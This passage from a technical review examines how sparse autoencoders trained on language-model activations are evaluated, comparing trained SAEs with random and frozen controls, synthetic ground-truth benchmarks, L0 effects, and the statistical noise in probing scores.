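They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, with L0 between 80 and 320. The activations came from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The main results cover BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs.

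One of the four measures is causal editing with RAVEL, a benchmark that transfers latent values from one prompt to another. For example, transferring values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random live latents per SAE and then used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them.

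In their summary, the controls score 0.69 on one-latent probes, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The other comparisons are 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing, and 0.79 and 0.85 for explained variance. Across the L0 range, Korznikov and colleagues describe the gaps in one-latent probing as 0.001 to 0.07. But no single control achieves all of the summary figures, as the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma show (L0 is 160):

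| SAE | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, *k* = 1 | Probe accuracy, *k* = 5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which is much worse than the trained SAE at editing. The editing and reconstruction figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse on probes.

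The results for both language models show a small but consistent advantage for training:

| Layer and SAE design | Fully trained, *k* = 1 | Best control, *k* = 1 | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 87% |
| Gemma 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 99% |
| Gemma 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.758 | 84% |
| Gemma 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.736 | 75% |
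| Llama 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.752 | 95% |
| Llama 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.768 | 90% |

The last column uses 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, as its baseline. Korznikov and colleagues tested five controls in each setting because they tried two ways of choosing random starting weights. The trained SAE had the higher average in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 21. With only three seeds per SAE, the other nine comparisons may have missed a real difference. So the controls' scores don't collapse, but saying they "match" the trained SAE's scores overstates the result.

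The advantage of trained SAEs over random controls is easier to see with five latents. Korznikov and colleagues describe the gaps as 3% to 8%, but at layer 19 the trained BatchTopK SAE misclassifies 10% of examples, while the best control misclassifies 17%.

Causal editing is informative only at layer 12. An edit that never changes anything scores 0 for the intended attribute and 1 for the others, which averages to 0.5. At layer 19 and on Llama, the trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53 and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52, so none of them do much better than an edit with no effect. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and had a probe accuracy of exactly 0.5, but scored 0.485 on editing.

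### Matches by chance

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance, and a sparse probe uses the labels to find them.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two classes of text differ by 10 units along one direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, and activations within each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the separating direction, so the classes are only 0.2 units apart along it, and a single threshold classifies 54% of texts correctly. But the best of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.09, which puts the classes 0.9 units apart and raises accuracy to 67%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real activations vary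 much more in some directions than in others.

If this explanation is right, larger random dictionaries should score higher. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found this for untrained TopK SAEs on two image models. Their scores for matching human-labelled concepts rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The study therefore subtracts the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's, and sparse probing could use the same correction.

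Chance matches are a less convincing explanation for the scores of trained SAEs. In preliminary tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, dictionary size hardly affected the accuracy of SAE probes, although those probes used more latents. Chance matches also explain the frozen encoder's scores better than the frozen decoder's, because training still determines when the frozen decoder's latents fire.

### Learning that remains in the controls

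A *k*-sparse probe uses only the code, which the encoder computes. The decoder affects that code only during training. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so freezing the encoder is a better null test for probing. With patterns drawn uniformly at random, the frozen encoder scored 0.05 to 0.12 below the trained SAE across the six settings. This loss is clearer than the summary suggests, but the frozen encoder still kept between 61% and 80% of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy.

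*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) provides further evidence that the encoder matters. It uses cosine similarity to score latents in the encoder of BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B. With this change, one-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, while reconstruction stayed the same. One-latent accuracy can therefore differ greatly between SAEs, even though freezing the decoder barely changes it. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed with cosine similarity, so the two measures are sensitive to different things.

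Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the frozen decoder in the summary at random, but from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they lean towards the directions in which activations vary most. When the directions were uniformly random instead, the BatchTopK version at layer 12 dropped from 0.570 to 0.430 in explained variance and from 0.692 to 0.669 in probe accuracy. For JumpReLU, probe accuracy was slightly higher with uniform directions.

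The soft-frozen decoder has much more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has almost no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. But a latent doesn't have to reach the feature to make use of it. If *s* is the starting direction and *f* is a feature perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

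which satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.09 for the best random direction. Tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 still allow cosines of 0.44 and 0.31. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but one-latent probe accuracy only from 0.659 to 0.637.

Ordinary SAEs may not move far from their random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that after 10% of training, the directions in a JumpReLU SAE still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values, although its explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. They suspect that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.895 between the starting and final directions of a small SAE on Pythia-160M, so requiring a cosine of at least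 0.8 would hardly have constrained it.

The SAE may still have learned something. In the same study, directions barely moved between checkpoints while the latents' firing patterns changed a great deal. If the same is true of a soft-frozen SAE, it is closer to a slightly restricted SAE than to a random one. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the limit on movement did lower explained variance, from 0.852 to 0.785.

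*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a dictionary that requires no SAE training. The dictionary's 16,000 concepts come from Gemma 3 4B's unembedding matrix, which converts the model's final activations into predictions of the next token. On four SAEBench datasets, sparse probes on this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of the SAE's above-chance accuracy, and they matched the SAE when they could use 50 concepts. The directions come from a trained model, so this isn't a null test, but it shows that an SAE can get a good probe score without discovering anything beyond what the model's own weights already make easy to find.

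### Measures that separate trained and random SAEs

The trained SAEs explained more variance than the controls in all 30 comparisons. At layer 12, the trained BatchTopK SAE left 15% of the variance unexplained, and the frozen decoder left 43%. On Llama, the trained SAEs left about 20% unexplained, and the frozen decoder left at least 57%. Training improves reconstruction, but good reconstruction is not evidence that the latents are faithful.

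Measures based on recurrence across seeds also change sharply. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 had high interpretability scores, but their latents didn't recur across seeds. For SAEs with frozen decoders, the shared feature ratio is close to zero by construction if each seed gives new random directions. No pair of these SAEs passed Li's ablation test.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, suggests a stricter interpretability test. A language model named the concept behind each unit and wrote passages about it, and the researchers checked whether the unit fired on them. They also tested units on passages written for a different unit's concept. On these mismatched passages, neurons and random directions still passed 36% to 66% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE latents. A test with only the matching passages would not show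 this difference.

In the first version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later version, they claim only that current metrics are insufficient to certify meaningful features, and present the controls as a protocol for future work, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The narrower conclusion fits the results much better. A score that stays high under a null test is weak evidence for a trained SAE, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has failed. No one seems to have published a detailed reply to the study.

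### The missing test of the fake feature ratio

No published study appears to report the fake feature ratio (FFR) for any of these controls, and the values are hard to predict.

An SAE on a random language model could easily have a lower FFR than one on a trained model. Heap and colleagues found that latents in random models tend to fire on only one or a few tokens, and such latents rarely exceed the 10% threshold on random text. If the FFR were lower, a model that has learned nothing would score better than a trained one, so a low FFR could not be a sign of learned features.

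A random encoder might instead have a higher FFR. Activations often share a large common component, so a random direction that points along it would produce a high output on almost any token. The random directions in *SAE-Audit* behaved somewhat like this, although they lacked the learned thresholds that could suppress such latents in a frozen encoder. If the controls had a much higher FFR than trained SAEs at the same L0 and dictionary size, training would be removing latents that fire on almost anything. This would be the best evidence so far that FFR detects a real defect.

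The controls and the trained SAE might also have about the same FFR. The ratio would then mostly reflect the language model's activations and the SAE's settings, so calling the latents "fake" would be unjustified. Or a frozen decoder might have a lower FFR than a trained SAE. Its random directions can't line up with the few directions that are active on most tokens, so it might have to spread those few over many latents that each fire less often. Sun and colleagues' evidence that dense latents reflect real structure makes this plausible, and in that case an SAE would score better partly because it represents the model less accurately.

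With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on random tokens, even the worst control would have an FFR below 2.2%, so a large difference could look small as a percentage. Researchers would again need counts on both random and ordinary text.

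## Tests against known features, and the noise in the scores

Random controls show how an SAE scores when it has learned little. Researchers also need to know whether the score rises when an SAE has learned the right features, and they can check this only on data whose features they chose themselves. They write a list of features, generate artificial activations from it, and train SAEs on the activations alone.

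### Activations built from a known list

*SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features, each with a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, the same width as GPT-2 small. Its software generates each activation in five steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from a bell curve, with weak correlations between features.
2. It switches on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give the most common features a firing probability of up to 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
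3. It gives each active feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5.
4. It applies a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, where each parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
5. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

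The hierarchy imitates concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", the kind that lead to absorption in real SAEs. On average, 34 features are active at once. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, so the features are in superposition. If 33 other features are active, their small overlaps add up to noise about a fifth as large as the feature itself.

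The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so it can have a separate latent for at most a quarter of the features. The benchmark's creators chose this size because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the language model has features.

### Directions and firing

GT-MCC measures how well the SAE's directions match the true ones. It pairs latents with features by the Hungarian algorithm, as Paulo and Belrose did for latents from two seeds, and averages the similarity over the pairs:

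$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(D, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (j,i)} |d_j \cdot v_i|$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of latent *j*, $v_i$ is the true direction of feature *i*, *N* is the number of features, and all directions have length one. Suppose latent 1 has similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 with three features, and latent 2 has similarities of 0.85, 0.2 and 0.3. Pairing latent 1 with its closest feature would leave latent 2 with a similarity of 0.3 at best. The algorithm instead pairs latent 1 with the second feature and latent 2 with the first, which gives a GT-MCC of (0.8 + 0.85) ÷ 2 = 0.825. Random directions would score roughly 0.15 on this benchmark, not 0, because each would lie near some feature by chance.

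Firing F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and treats the latent's firing as a prediction that the feature is present. The SAE's score is the mean F1 over its latents.

GT-MCC and F1 can disagree because a latent can have the right direction and still fire too often. Making the strengths of features more variable raised GT-MCC and lowered F1 for every SAE design tested. Large strengths made the directions easier to find, while small ones became hard to tell apart from interference.

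Matryoshka had the best F1 of the five designs, peaking at about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained on the activations to detect the 4,096 most frequent features had a mean F1 of 0.974. Their mean accuracy was 99.98%, but a classifier that never detected anything would get at least 99.2%.

The probes had a large advantage over the SAEs because they had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature. But a latent that fires above a fixed threshold is also a linear classifier, so the probes' F1 of 0.974 is close to the best that such latents could achieve. Interference between features therefore explains only a small part of the SAEs' shortfall, and the rest comes from how the SAEs learn. This result applies only to data where every feature is a single direction, which may not be true of language models.

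### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *SynthSAEBench*, the SAEs that reconstructed the data best were not the best at finding its features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but had poor GT-MCC and F1 scores. When the same features were squeezed into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance, while both scores fell. They seem to have used the overlaps between features to rebuild activations from the wrong latents. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstruction.

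Korznikov and colleagues found a larger gap on simpler data. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features that fire independently, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the same number of latents and a target L0 of 20. They measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest latent.

When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. In the BatchTopK SAE, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

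In a more realistic version, firing rates ranged from about 1 in 300,000 samples to 1 in 16. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. At these rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firing, so an SAE can miss thousands of rare features with little effect on its explained variance.

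This data is harder than "simple" suggests, because it has so many features in only 100 dimensions. A typical feature has a cosine of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, and interference from the other active features is about 0.44 times a feature's own strength, twice as much as in the larger benchmark. The low recovery rates may not carry over to language models, whose activations have far more dimensions.

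The ranking of designs also differs between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, TopK matched the true directions best and Matryoshka worst, although *SynthSAEBench* had ranked Matryoshka first. *SynthSAEBench* did not test plain TopK, used a different matching score, and changed how training revives dead Matryoshka latents. An SAE can be scored exactly when the true features are known, but the score still depends on how the SAE is trained as well as on its design.

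### The wrong number of active latents

Setting L0 too low can also cause an SAE to learn the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that the SAE then mixes features that tend to occur together.

A small example shows how mixing features can lower an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and have strength 1. A occurs alone on 30% of tokens, B alone on 10%, and both together on 30%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. With the correct directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.3. If it replaces the latent for B with one halfway between A and B, it reconstructs those tokens exactly and loses only half of B's squared strength when B occurs alone. Its average squared error drops to 0.05, but it no longer has a latent for B.

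Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same behaviour in trained SAEs. In one experiment, on average two of five perpendicular features were active at a time, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, the latents picked up a negative component of it. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two topics rarely appear together.

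The next test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one given the true directions and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training for reconstruction therefore pushes the SAE away from the correct features, and a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal L0 would reject the correct one. Setting L0 too high did less harm. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the right features, but one whose L0 started at 2 never fully recovered.

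For real models, where the true L0 is unknown, they propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Mixed latents share components, which raises this average, and in the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes also did best at roughly that L0. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from artificial data, partly because one Gemma curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0.

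Part of the improvement that Kantamneni and colleagues found in SAE probes at higher L0 may therefore reflect better latents, not just a less sparse code. The FaithfulSAE experiments used 64 active latents for Gemma 2 2B and 48 for LLaMA 3.2 1B. If the estimate of 200 carries over to those layers and dictionary sizes, many of their latents mix features regardless of the text the SAEs were trained on. Raising L0 from 64 to 200 would also roughly triple the highest possible fake feature ratio (FFR), so the FFR could rise even as the latents improved.

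### Probe scores and GT-MCC

Researchers can also use artificial data to test the benchmarks themselves. In his May 2026 audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, using five designs at each of seven L0 levels, and checked whether the SAEs with better probe scores also had better latents.

He created 92 classification tasks with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Some required the probe to detect a single feature. Others required a combination of features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", because a human label may not correspond to one feature of the model. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and treated these as covered.

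The next table gives the Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and GT-MCC. It is 1 if both scores rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| What the probe detects | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One covered feature | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| A combination of covered features | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
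| One uncovered feature | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| A combination of uncovered features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The first two rows are the best evidence so far that sparse probing measures something real. SAEs with higher probe scores tend to have directions closer to the true feature directions.

However, the score gets close to its maximum long before the SAEs are perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detects single covered features with over 99% accuracy, although GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. This probably explains why the correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.49. Combinations are harder to detect, so scores on them still separate the SAEs at *k* = 16.

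Probe accuracy predicts firing F1 less well. Their correlation for single covered features is 0.31 at *k* = 1, 0.46 at *k* = 4 and −0.22 at *k* = 16. A probe can set its own threshold on a latent, so its accuracy doesn't fall when the latent fires weakly in the absence of its feature.

### Negative controls

The uncovered features in the last two rows are a negative control. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, a probe's success at detecting it should be unrelated to the quality of the latents. The correlations are mostly near zero or negative. But in a variant of the data where features fire 1.5 times as often, the correlation for single uncovered features at *k* = 16 was 0.73, perhaps because the probes could use latents for related features. That estimate comes from only nine SAEs, including a perfect one and three that Chanin deliberately damaged.

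He also damaged a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one version he shuffled the decoder directions, so that each latent fired as before but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Five-latent accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.7% in the default version of the test and did not change in sae-probes, the version with 113 datasets. Sparse probing can't detect this kind of damage because the probe never uses the decoder. GT-MCC depends only on the decoder, so its correlation with probe accuracy must arise because training usually improves the encoder and decoder together. The correlation might not hold for a method that improved only one of them.

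In another version, he replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the firing threshold to keep L0 the same. Accuracy fell to about 74% in both tests, so the random SAE kept roughly two thirds of the original's above-chance accuracy. The frozen encoders in the random-control study gave a similar result. Someone who saw only the 74% figure might mistake the random SAE for a weak but working one.

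### Noise from rerunning the probe

Even a valid score is of little use for small comparisons if it changes from run to run. Chanin tested one SAE five times and changed only the random seed of the evaluation, so any difference between the scores was noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs with one score each must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

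before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The factor 2.78 comes from the *t*-distribution and would be 1.96 if he knew the standard deviation exactly instead of estimating it from five runs.

For an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the thresholds are:

| Score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
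| Default probing, *k* = 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Default probing, *k* = 5 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The default test with one latent is by far the noisiest of the four. Korznikov and colleagues used it for their main comparison, where the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the best frozen SAE scored 0.69. The gap of 0.03 is smaller than 0.035, so it could easily be noise if each score came from a single run.

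But the threshold comes from a different SAE, and the noise varies between SAEs. On the three other SAEs in the audit, the standard deviation was between 0.003 and 0.006, which gives thresholds of 0.012 to 0.024. The gap would exceed all of these. The two scores are also averages over three seeds, and averaging reduces the noise. For averages of *S* runs, the formula becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times \sqrt{2/S} \times s$$

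For three runs, this gives about 2.3*s*, or 0.02 even for the noisiest SAE. (Chanin states the result as roughly 1.6*s*, which does not follow from his formula.) By this standard, the gap is too large to be noise from the probes alone.

Retraining an SAE from another seed also adds noise to its score. In the frozen-SAE experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.014 for the frozen one, both above the 0.009 from rerunning the probes. With three seeds each, a difference of 0.03 is not statistically significant, as Korznikov and colleagues also found. With five latents, the gap between the same two SAEs is more than four times the single-run threshold.

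The FaithfulSAE results average over two seeds, so the same formula gives a threshold of 4.3*s*. Cho and colleagues did not report *s*, but if retraining and retesting an SAE changed its accuracy by a standard deviation of only 0.25 percentage points, a difference would have to exceed one point to be reliable. Eleven of the 12 wins for self-generated text were smaller than that.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

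Most new SAE methods are small changes to existing ones, so a benchmark should be able to rank close variants. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He scored all 12 SAEs at nine points during training and split the variation in each score into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between points in the same training run. In simulations with pure noise, differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total variation less than once in 1,000 trials.

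Only seven of 34 scores passed this 20% mark. Four were basic measures: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent (27%), sae-probes with five latents (25%), and one score from the causal-editing benchmark RAVEL (25%). Default probing with one latent reached only 5%, while differences between seeds made up 71%. On that test, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, so a researcher with one seed would have chosen a variant more or less at random.

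The basic measures separate the variants most reliably, but the artificial data shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong features. Sae-probes is the best compromise in the audit because it has little noise and its score reflects at least some differences between variants. Its correlation with GT-MCC is less certain, because the artificial tasks imitated sparse probing in general, not the 113 datasets in sae-probes.

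Scores agreed much better on SAEs that differed substantially. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 across four SAEs with two designs and two L0 levels, but 0.08 across the similar Matryoshka variants. Default probing with one latent tended to rank those variants in the opposite order to default probing with ten.

Two scores based on ablation did badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes latents linked to an unwanted attribute and measures how much less a biased probe relies on that attribute. It gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one class and checks that probes for other classes still work. At its standard setting, it had almost no correlation with GT-MCC (−0.03).

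### No such test for the fake feature ratio

Neither the audit nor the three other studies of artificial data tests the FFR or any other ratio of spurious latents. The experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues with 100 known features comes closest. It supports recurrence across seeds as a sign of a correct latent, at least on simple data, but provides no evidence about latents that fire often on random input.

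A test of the FFR would be fairly easy to design. Artificial activations have no tokens to randomize, but a researcher could remove the hierarchy and correlations among features while keeping each feature's firing rate, much as random token order removes the structure of sentences. The researcher could then compare the latents with the true directions and check whether those above the 10% threshold are more likely to match no feature.

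The benchmark's settings suggest that the FFR can count correct latents as "fake". Under the benchmark's published formula for firing rates, about 15 of the 16,384 features are active on more than 10% of samples. If the randomized data kept those rates, an SAE with a perfect latent for each of the 4,096 most frequent features would have about 15 "fake" latents, an FFR of nearly 0.4%. That is slightly more than the 14 that Cho and colleagues counted in their GPT-2 SAEs.
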